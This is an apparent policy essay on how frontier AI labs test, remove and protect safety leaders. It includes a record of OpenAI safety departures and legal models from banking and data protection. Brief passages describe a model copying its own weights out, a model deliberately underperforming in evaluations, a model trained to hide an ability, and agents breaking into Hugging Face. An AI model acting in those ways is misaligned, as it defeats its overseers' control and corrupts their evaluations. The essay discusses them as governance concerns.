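Candour is the best quality to test first. The CQC's guidance, which Kark and Russell quote, lists as examples of mismanagement suppressing reports that might compromise the organisation, giving a public authority inaccurate information without taking competent steps to check it, and failing to protect staff who raise concerns. These examples would apply to an AI lab almost unchanged. An assessor could take references from people who had worked under the candidate as well as above them. Better still, the assessor could be given confidential access to a risk assessment the candidate had signed and compare it with the raw results to see what had been left out.

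Conflicts of interest are easier to assess because most are documented. A candidate can list shares, options, loans, close relationships and any promise of a future job. Deciding how to handle these conflicts is harder. Many of the people who know most about frontier models own part of a company that makes them, so banning such holdings outright would exclude many good candidates. A regulator could require disclosure from everyone and reserve stricter remedies for the few people who can approve a release.

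Examiners can test technical skill if they set problems they have already solved. They could train a small model to hide a dangerous ability and give the candidate two days to find out what it can do. A candidate who missed the ability might still do well by writing honestly about how little two days of testing could rule out. Someone who found nothing and declared the model safe would worry an examiner much more.

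An incident exercise would be closer to the reactor simulator. In one possible scenario, it is two in the morning, a monitoring system reports that a model may be copying its own weights to an outside server, the chief executive is on a plane, and a launch is due at nine. The examiners would assess whether the candidate can find out who has authority to shut the model down, whether they preserve the logs, and how long they wait for certainty before acting. Like reactor operators, safety leaders should probably repeat this every year with a new scenario. The NRC's trouble with unrealistic simulators and exam security suggests that a lab shouldn't write and mark its own exercise. Some firms might prefer to run such drills for whole teams, which would also show how well the organisation responds.

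Examiners couldn't mark a candidate's decision about an unprecedented risk, because nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a new model gives slightly better advice on growing viruses than the last one, two evaluators suspect that it deliberately underperformed in testing, a third disagrees, and a rival plans to release something similar next week. Sensible people could argue for launching, waiting a month or stopping altogether. Examiners could still mark how carefully the candidate reasoned and whether they noticed the weak points in the evidence.

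Forecasting might help a little. A regulator could ask safety leaders to put probabilities on events whose outcome will be known within a year, such as whether the next model will pass a particular biology evaluation, and score their forecasts. Over several years this would expose people who are severely overconfident. But someone who is good at predicting next year's evaluation results could still be bad at recognising a danger that has never occurred before. If a regulator does approve safety leaders, its approval letters should list what it tested, so that a board doesn't mistake an honest record and a good performance in an exercise for proof of sound judgement.

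## How safety leaders have left or been removed

A safety leader could pass a demanding test and be out of the post a few months later. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro to lead its preparedness work in February 2026, and by August he had a narrower job at the same company. Nobody has suggested that he did anything wrong, and he may have preferred the new job. Outsiders often can't tell a routine change from the removal of an inconvenient leader, though they can learn much more from some kinds of departure than from others.

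### Five routes out of a post

A dismissal shows that the company wanted the person gone, but rarely shows why. Employers usually keep their reasons private, partly to protect the employee and partly to avoid a lawsuit, and the employee will give the version most favourable to themselves. The company's treatment of other people who did the same thing can help explain the decision. If ten engineers broke a rule and only the one who had criticised a launch lost her job, the rule probably wasn't the real reason.

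Reassignment draws less attention. When a company moves a safety leader to different work, the leader keeps their salary and shares and has little reason to complain. The move may even be a promotion. Outsiders learn only that the company preferred to have the person elsewhere, though how long the safety post then stays empty is also worth tracking.

A company can also abolish a post or merge it with another without criticizing the person who held it. The work often continues under somebody else, and it then matters whether that person has the same powers as the previous leader, such as being able to refuse to sign a risk assessment. Laws against unfair dismissal may not help much, because the company can truthfully say that it hasn't dismissed anyone.

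People who resign in protest usually explain why, and their explanations are the best evidence of what an insider believed, especially when speaking out cost them money. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, said he gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. But these explanations give only one side of an argument that the person lost, possibly for good reasons.

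Most people leave for ordinary reasons, such as a better offer, illness or exhaustion. Those who leave quietly may still have been unhappy. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

These routes often overlap. A head of safety might accept another company's offer the same week her team is placed under a research executive, and even she might not be sure whether she left because of the reorganization or the offer.

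### OpenAI's departures since 2024

OpenAI has the longest public record of such changes.

| Date | Person and post | How they left |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, researchers | Dismissal for alleged leaks |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, heads of Superalignment | Resignation, in Leike's case in protest; OpenAI then closed the team |
| July 2024 | Aleksander Madry, head of preparedness | Reassignment to AI reasoning |
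| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, head of the AGI readiness team | Resignation; OpenAI closed the team |
| April 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, head of preparedness | Reassignment to healthcare projects, later to recruiting |
| Early 2026 | Ryan Beiermeister, safety executive | Dismissal for alleged discrimination |
| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems | Departure as OpenAI merged safety with research |
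| July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro, head of preparedness | Reassignment; OpenAI denies closing his team |
| October 2026 | Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, safety staff | Dismissal for allegedly mishandling information |
| October 2026 | David Robinson, leader of safety reporting | Resignation in protest |

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and Izmailov after an internal investigation, but it was not clear what information the company suspected them of leaking, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner belonged to Superalignment, the team OpenAI set up in 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Izmailov had recently moved from that team to reasoning research.

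Aschenbrenner later gave his own account, which Zvi summarises in *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo about protecting the company's models and secrets from espionage, especially by China, and he shared it with the board after a major security incident. He said human resources gave him an official warning for sharing it. About the leak, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

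If his account is accurate, the warning is more troubling than the dismissal. An employer can reasonably object when documents leave the company, but directors will have trouble supervising executives if those executives are their only source of information about security.

Beiermeister held a more senior post. CNN (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI fired her after she opposed an "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she called "absolutely false", and that the decision had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. Pornography is far removed from catastrophic risk, but in both areas outsiders struggle to verify why someone was fired, because the evidence is in a personnel file that only the employer can read.

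Leike gave much more detail when he resigned in May 2024. He said his team had been struggling to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total, and that he had reached a breaking point with the leadership over its priorities. A director could have quickly checked the complaint about computing power against company records. His broader charge, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", is much harder to test. It became the headline of Goldman and Kahn (2024), *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

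Sutskever left the same week, six months after voting to dismiss the company's chief executive. He spoke warmly of the company in his farewell message, so anyone relying on that message alone would consider his departure ordinary.

Fortune (2024) reported that of some 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, only about 16 remained by August 2024. Kokotajlo thought the departures were uncoordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up". If one in five members of a technology team leaves in a normal year, and each person decides independently, the chance of losing 14 or more out of 30 in a year is about one in a thousand. Colleagues influence each other, so the true chance is higher, but ordinary turnover is still a poor explanation for losing almost half the group.

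Brundage followed in October, as Meyer reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (2024). He left partly because OpenAI limited what he could publish while he worked there.

Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote in an essay in The Atlantic explaining his resignation, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He objected to the company's habit of releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems emerged, and he wanted precautions closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. He also called for more use of safety expertise from other fields and for new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is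 watching, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had paused some training in August, but only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which is roughly the pattern Robinson was complaining about. His essay is mainly about culture, so a regulator couldn't use it to find that a particular person had failed. But he had seen the company's safety reporting from the inside for 12 launches, so his general judgement deserves some weight.

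### Merging safety with research

OpenAI has moved every head of preparedness to other work. Madry held the post for about nine months. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry was at one point the only person in a safety-focused role with any real power. Candela had left the post by April 2025. Scandinaro took it ten months later and held it for about five months. By comparison, the English hospital chief executives whose short tenures worried Kark and Russell stayed for almost three years.

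A head of preparedness needs time to learn which evaluations to trust and which executives to press, and nobody has held the job for long. Each of these moves may have made sense on its own. Madry is a respected researcher, and reasoning models became one of OpenAI's most important products.

Johannes Heidecke left OpenAI in July 2026, when the company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese. He had joined in 2021 and run safety systems since 2024. Saachi Jain became interim head. According to Stan (2026), *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, this was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed safety under a research leader. OpenAI's explanation was similar to the one it gave for closing the Superalignment team in 2024, when it said it was integrating the group more deeply into its research.

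Then the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July, and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over its subject areas, with separate people responsible for biology and cyberattacks. OpenAI told The Next Web and ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026) that it had not disbanded the team, and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

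The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that nobody disputes the division by subject. Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. The two accounts differ mainly on whether specialists in different places who report to one executive still count as a team. It matters more whether Jain sees all their results together and can delay a launch, which OpenAI's statement didn't cover.

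There is a serious case for placing safety staff with engineers, beyond Mark Chen's wish to involve them earlier. The Next Web notes that colleagues can send warnings to a central risk team and then forget about them. An expert who works alongside the engineers can change a model before anyone has announced a launch date. Many companies have moved their security staff into product teams for this reason.

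Critics reply that no single team now considers all of a model's risks together. If a model is fairly good at both hacking and hiding what it does, the cyber specialist and the monitoring specialist might each find their own result acceptable, while someone who saw both would want to stop. It also becomes harder to establish afterwards who made a bad decision, since the people who make it work in the teams that are trying to release the product. Leike told the Financial Times that the company was ignoring safety in favour of shiny products, much as he had said when he left.

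In early August OpenAI slowed its next model because its skill at cyberattacks had reached a threshold the company considered critical. This is some evidence that OpenAI can still slow a model over safety concerns after integration. The evidence isn't strong, because a team that broke up in late July could have done much of the testing behind the decision. The next few launches will provide better evidence.

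### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff in simultaneous meetings. Tomek Korbak had been its technical contact for METR, the nonprofit it brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team, according to Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

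On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, by Wall Street Journal reporters in Hindustan Times, OpenAI's security staff questioned several employees and asked three of them to unlock their personal phones.

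According to Balesni, the investigators suspected that Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, was the leaker. They wanted to see the three employees' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and found that some of the chats deleted messages automatically. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information, and all three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

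The dismissed researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons for firing them. Korbak says the company told him it was for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express reproduces in full in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal that labs should avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning from people. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it, and that he removed company secrets first. He and Korbak both say OpenAI's leaders also cited their disappearing messages.

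Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she says she asked it to remove that access almost a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, and she says she reported it immediately and showed it to nobody. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself. It may have objected to something she did with the access, but it hasn't said what.

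OpenAI's public explanation has been broader than any of these. On the day of the dismissals, it said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. On 9 October, it said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what they had described in a public letter. It told NPR that the violations had happened more than once and involved more than the work with outside evaluators. It also said that Signal was not an approved app, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. It has consistently denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns.

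OpenAI hasn't published the investigation, identified the information, or quoted the rules it says the three broke. The researchers have apparently not published the authorisation that Balesni describes or the surviving Signal messages. Some messages no longer exist, so even an honest inquiry might not establish what they contained.

Labs have good reason to protect their model designs. Even Anthropic, which has promised METR access similar to an employee's, tells its staff not to discuss model architectures with METR. Disappearing messages are also a problem for investigators. Since 2021 American regulators have fined banks and brokers more than $2 billion for failing to keep messages that staff sent about business on apps such as WhatsApp and Signal. But bankers have clear rules about this. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. In their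 letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups.

Wiblin thinks in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed from person to person. The different reasons and simultaneous meetings don't prove much on their own, since three people can break three different rules, and a company might meet with them at the same time so that nobody could warn the others. It is more suspicious that OpenAI gave Wang a reason and then said it had no problem with the conduct involved. The most useful missing information is how many other employees used disappearing messages with outsiders, and what happened to them. If OpenAI found dozens and dismissed only three prominent critics, its explanation would be hard to believe.

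Zvi notes that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons for not explaining the dismissals, even if they were justified. Balesni later said that part of him hoped the episode was just a badly run investigation "mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman asking what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and set a deadline of 13 November.

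The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but on 16 November the company signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi calls the agreements short pilots that fall well below the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. The assessors have no access to the company's internal chat system, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The three former employees argue that this arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

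None of the three was a head of function, but the case matters to safety leaders. Leaders learn about problems from staff at that level, and Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise concerns. A head of safety also has more contact with auditors, officials and rival labs than a researcher does, so vague rules about outside contact put her at greater risk. Almost anyone who has worked at a company for several years has an old permission that nobody cancelled or has had a conversation on the wrong app.

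Korbak also says his final meeting was with OpenAI's head of safety. A safety leader may therefore have to carry out a dismissal that her staff regard as retaliation, and she will find it hard to refuse if her job is no more secure than theirs. The three addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, among others, but the public reply came from the company's research leaders. The committee may have looked into the case privately. If it did, telling the staff would have been an easy way to reassure them.

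### Departures at the other labs

The nearest match to OpenAI's October dismissals is an earlier dispute in Google's research division, before the 2023 merger that created Google DeepMind. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who jointly led Google's Ethical AI team, left after an argument about a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google said it had accepted her resignation, and she said it had fired her. Two months later Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, and accused her of moving confidential files outside the company. She had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

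Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to generative AI work, giving an explanation much like OpenAI's. Around the start of 2026, several people who led parts of xAI's safety work, including the head of product safety, announced that they were leaving but didn't give reasons.

Anthropic's known cases are mostly resignations. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team, left in February 2026 with a public letter about how hard it is to let one's values govern one's actions. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September and warned that some people in the industry thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. The one known change of Responsible Scaling Officer, from McCandlish to Kaplan, appears to have been an ordinary handover between founders.

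Counting these cases is not a sound way to rank the labs. Reporters have covered OpenAI more closely than its rivals since 2023, and its former employees are unusually willing to talk. If a lab's staff keep quiet because of contracts, loyalty or valuable shares, fewer of its cases will become public. OpenAI also loses many people who don't work on safety. Business Insider had counted 12 departing executives in 2026 by mid-August, including a chief revenue officer who announced her exit after eight months. A fair comparison would need a dated list of everyone who has held each safety post, and none of the labs publishes one.

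### Removing the chief executive

The chief executive is usually the hardest safety leader to remove. On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They could decide this alone because they controlled the nonprofit at the top of the company and had no stockholders to consult.

Altman returned five days later after pressure from employees and investors, according to Fortune (2025). About 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that he return and the board resign, according to Transformer. They threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, quickly negotiated Altman's return amid fears that OpenAI would split, according to Fortune (2024). Many employees also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI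 at about $86 billion.

The directors gave the staff almost no evidence at the time. Later reporting suggested that they believed Altman had misled them, most notably by giving one director the false impression that another wanted their fellow director Helen Toner off the board. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He had been waiting until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. He then wrote a 52-page memo for the independent directors, relying heavily on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

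Given his testimony, the vote was probably not a whim. But the directors had relied heavily on one executive's material and hadn't raised their concerns with Altman before acting. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for OpenAI's new board, criticised them for this in March 2024. A board that wants such a decision to last probably needs the kind of fair procedure that the Irish tribunal required of a financial regulator.

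WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which leaves open whether it would have justified removal. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and The Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information. Some may have withheld important evidence, since Altman was already their boss again.

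The affair shows what can happen when directors dismiss a chief executive whom the staff want to keep, but not whether a board could stop a dangerous model. Altman regained his seat on the board in March 2024, while three of the four directors who had voted against him, including Toner, lost theirs. When Toner was asked in November 2026 whether she would do it again, she said "of course" and added that the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She also argued that people are in a bad position if their hopes for the future depend on one trustworthy person.

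Leike, Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and another safety-minded colleague, Cullen O'Keefe, apparently did not sign the staff letter, although Leike called on the board to resign. All four had left OpenAI by the end of May 2024. Three of them resigned, and people who distrusted the leadership had reasons both to withhold their signatures and to leave, so the departures do not by themselves show that OpenAI retaliated.

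The OpenAI Foundation's directors can still legally replace the company's board, and through it the chief executive, but the financial pressure against doing so has grown. A recent share buyback valued OpenAI at $852 billion, about ten times its 2023 valuation, so employees with shares have much more to lose. Directors who tried again to remove the chief executive would need evidence they could show the staff on the first day and a successor who stood by the decision. In 2023 the board chose Murati as interim chief executive, and within days she supported Altman's return.

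## Rules that protect safety officers from dismissal

In 2023, OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss their chief executive but couldn't make the dismissal last. A chief executive can usually dismiss a safety officer much more easily.

Paul Moore was head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS until its chief executive, James Crosby, removed him in a reorganisation in late 2004. Moore told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that he had lost his job for warning that the bank was growing too fast. An earlier investigation by the accountants KPMG, carried out for HBOS, had found no support for his claims. HBOS came close to collapse in 2008, but that doesn't prove Moore's account of his dismissal, because banks can fail for reasons their risk managers never raised. It is still a concern that Crosby, whom Moore says he had annoyed, was able to remove him.

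A chief executive who can dismiss the safety officer may never need to do so, because an officer who expects to lose her job over a refusal will refuse only in extreme cases, and may persuade herself not to refuse even then. If she does refuse, her veto lasts only until the company replaces her with someone who will approve the decision.

### Requiring the board's approval

Article 76 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive prevents a bank's chief executive from unilaterally dismissing the head of risk management, who "shall not be removed without prior approval" from the management body "in its supervisory function", meaning the people who oversee the executives. In Germany, they sit on a separate supervisory board, and at a bank with a single board, they are the non-executive directors. The head of risk can also warn them directly.

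The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/1619* (2024) gave member states until January 2026 to extend this protection to the heads of compliance and internal audit. National bank supervisors enforce the rule, and the European Central Bank enforces it at the largest banks in the euro area.

The British version, in the 2016 text of the PRA Rulebook's *Risk Committee*, requires approval from "the management body" to remove the risk officer but omits the reference to that body's supervisory function. British boards usually include the chief executive, who may therefore have a vote even when seeking the removal.

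In the United States, firms that deal in swaps must have a chief compliance officer, who makes sure the firm follows the rules. A swap is a contract to exchange payments, such as a fixed interest rate for a variable one. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates most of this market. Under its rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), "only the board of directors or the senior officer" may remove the compliance officer. A CFTC amendment (2018) defines the senior officer as the chief executive or an equivalent. The chief executive can therefore fire the compliance officer without the board, but the head of trading can't.

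The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates swaps based on particular securities, has a stricter rule. Under *Designation of chief compliance officer for security-based swap dealers* in the eCFR, the officer's pay and removal both "require the approval of a majority of the board of directors". Including pay makes sense because a chief executive who couldn't dismiss an officer might otherwise cut her bonus every year until she left.

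The CFTC also has a rule, reproduced on FindLaw, for swap data repositories, which collect records of these trades. The board must approve the compliance officer's removal, though the chief executive may choose the officer and set their pay. The rule also bars directors and the chief executive from requiring changes to the officer's annual compliance report. A lab could easily adopt this restriction for its risk assessments.

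The choice between these wordings would matter at Anthropic, where two of the seven directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, run the company. Under the SEC's wording, removing the Responsible Scaling Officer would take four votes, so the Amodeis would need to persuade two of the other five directors. If only those five could vote, as under the EU rule, removal would take three votes. Anthropic's current policy doesn't require a board vote.

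A board-approval rule changes who decides on a dismissal but doesn't limit the reasons for it. Directors could still approve firing a risk officer for blocking a profitable deal. They would also hear most of the case from the executives she had blocked, unless they spoke to her too.

### Limiting the reasons

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations to have a data protection officer, who monitors how they handle personal information. Under Article 38(3), the organisation may not tell officers how to carry out their tasks, and officers "shall not be dismissed or penalised" for performing them. Data protection authorities can fine an organisation that breaks these rules, and a dismissed officer can go to court.

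In *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the dismissal of a data protection officer at a German company. The company had appointed her, its head of legal affairs, to the role in February 2018. That July it gave her notice, saying it was outsourcing both jobs. German law allows an employer to dismiss a data protection officer only for "just cause", a reason serious enough to justify ending the contract without notice. The lower German courts held that the reorganisation was not just cause.

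The company appealed, and the EU court ruled that German law could protect the officer more strongly than the GDPR does. It also held that the GDPR itself prohibits only dismissals connected with the officer's tasks, so without the German law, the officer would probably have had to show that the outsourcing was a pretext.

Within that limit, the court read the GDPR's protection broadly. It covers any decision that ends the officer's duties, puts the officer at a disadvantage or amounts to a penalty, and it applies to outside contractors as well as employees. National law may add protection, but it can't require a company to keep an officer who no longer has the necessary professional qualities or doesn't do the job properly.

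*X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023) concerned the removal of FC, who was data protection officer for several companies in a group and also chaired X-FAB's works council, the elected body that represents employees. In December 2017, the companies removed him as data protection officer at the request of the data protection authority in the German state of Thuringia. He sued, and the first two German courts ruled in his favor.

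The EU court held that national rules cannot keep an officer in post if a conflict of interest prevents them from acting independently. Germany's Federal Labour Court then ruled against FC in June 2023, five and a half years after his removal. Because of strong job protection, the company and its regulator had spent years in court over an officer both considered unsuitable.

A lab could adopt the GDPR's wording in one sentence, but it would first have to define the officer's tasks. Anthropic has already listed the duties of its Responsible Scaling Officer. They include approving decisions about models, so refusing approval would presumably count as performing the job. An officer with a vaguer job description would have more trouble proving that the company had punished her for doing her work.

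### Reporting a departure

Regulators can also require a company to tell them when a protected person leaves. Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF (2022), defines a departure as a resignation, a dismissal, an agreed termination or an "internal transfer". Internal transfers are the most relevant category for AI labs. A rule that covered only dismissals would not have applied to any of OpenAI's three heads of preparedness.

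Swap data repositories must tell the CFTC within two business days of removing a compliance officer or appointing a replacement, even a temporary one. British financial firms generally have seven business days to report that a senior manager has left, and must give details if they dismissed the person or the person resigned while under investigation. A regulator that receives such a notice can ask the former officer what happened. No frontier AI law yet requires a lab to report that its safety leader has left.

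If a director of a listed American company resigns over a disagreement about how it operates, the company must publicly describe the disagreement within four business days and file any letter the director wrote about it. When a senior executive leaves, the company only has to report the departure. If Anthropic completes its stock market listing, these rules will apply to its directors, but they will apply to the Responsible Scaling Officer only if that person is also a director or one of the top executives.

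Exit statements would work better if everyone who leaves a senior safety post had to write one, including people who leave happily. If only unhappy officers wrote them, filing one would amount to an accusation, and people who wanted another job in the industry would keep quiet. Officers might be franker if the full statement went to a regulator in confidence and the company published a shorter version.

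### What protects AI lab staff

No law protects AI safety leaders' posts in these ways. The laws that apply to them mostly bar employers from punishing employees for disclosing certain information to certain people.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They included Kokotajlo, who had risked nearly $2 million in equity to be free to criticise OpenAI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it protected people who reported illegal conduct, and the risks that worried these employees weren't illegal.

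The protections have improved since then, as the following table shows. Most of its details on California and the EU come from Kodama and Chen.

| Source | Who it covers | What they may report, and to whom | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Staff in California who assess or manage risk | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the frontier AI law; to the attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague on the risk staff who can investigate | Employees, by suing |
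| California's general labour law | All employees in California | A breach of any law; to the government, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate | State labour officials, and employees by suing |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Staff with contracts under EU law, for AI Act matters since August 2026 | Breaches of the AI Act; to the company or the authorities | National authorities and courts |
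| EU Code of Practice | People who work for signatories | Systemic risks; to the authorities | European Commission |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors, if Congress passes it | Security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law and failures to respond to specific dangers; to Congress, federal officials or a superior | Labor Department, then the courts |
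| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic staff | Breaches of the policy; to recipients inside the company | Anthropic |

SB 53 fills the gap that Sayidali and colleagues describe by protecting employees who report a danger even if it isn't illegal. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

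Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed which employees it protects. An engineer outside the risk staff who notices a catastrophic danger must rely on general labour law, which helps only if the lab has broken some rule. SB 53 also leaves journalists and outside evaluators such as METR off its list of recipients for protected reports.

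Congress has yet to pass a federal version. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in May 2025. An employee who won a case under it could get her job back and twice her lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Grassley tried to pass the bill in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Republican senators stopped two AI safety bills from being fast-tracked in September, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and Grassley's was presumably one of them.

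Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state frontier safety laws, including California's, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations and would override state laws immediately. If it also overrode SB 53's whistleblower sections, risk staff in California could lose their best protection. Obernolte also supports the whistleblower bill, so he may intend that bill to fill the gap, but Congress could pass one without the other.

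The labs have made promises of their own. Anthropic says it will protect staff from retaliation if they report breaches of its policy. It also promises that non-disparagement clauses will not stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clauses exist. An outside reviewer will check about once a year whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures.

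These are good promises, but it isn't clear that anyone outside Anthropic could enforce them. California's fines apply to the framework a lab publishes under SB 53, and Anthropic says it handles some legal requirements in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Unless the promise on retaliation also appears in one of those documents, the company might face only some embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit for breaking it.

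The labs that signed the EU Code agreed not to retaliate "in any form" against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. The Code's examples of retaliation include termination, demotion and negative evaluations. The Code also requires labs to keep their risk staff independent and reward them for estimating risk correctly. If the Commission enforces that requirement seriously, it could protect a safety leader more than the whistleblower rules do, because it applies to her ordinary work.

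California law gives a safety officer more protection for reporting a danger than for refusing to approve a release. If she thinks a model is too dangerous to release and reports the danger to the attorney general, SB 53 forbids her employer to punish her for it. She has a much weaker case if she only refuses to sign and the chief executive dismisses her for being too cautious. California law protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal, such as making a false statement about catastrophic risk, but releasing a dangerous model may be legal.

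A safety officer could improve her position by sending the chief executive a memo explaining the danger and her reasons for refusing. SB 53 covers warnings to a superior, so the memo could count as a protected disclosure. A lawyer would probably advise her to put every refusal in writing from her first week.

Even then, the officer would have to sue after losing her job. A court might award her money two years later, but the model would have been on sale for most of that time. A rule requiring the board to approve her dismissal applies before she leaves, while her refusal can still affect the launch.

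### Costs and ways around the rules

Some safety officers deserve to lose their jobs. An officer who understood the models of 2026 might not understand those of 2028, and another might be slow and disorganised. *Leistritz* mentions a minority of German legal writers who worried that strong protection creates economic pressure to keep an officer for the long term. A lab could reduce this problem by appointing its officer for a fixed term of perhaps three years and requiring board approval to remove her earlier. The non-executive directors should also decide whether to renew her term, so that she doesn't spend her third year trying to please the chief executive.

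If a company suspects an officer of theft or leaking, such as copying a model's weights to a personal computer, it can't wait for a board meeting. But it can cut off her access within minutes without removing her from the post. The rule should let management suspend access on its own authority, but require that the officer stay on full pay and that the directors decide the matter by a set, early deadline, because an open-ended suspension could easily become a dismissal that nobody has to approve.

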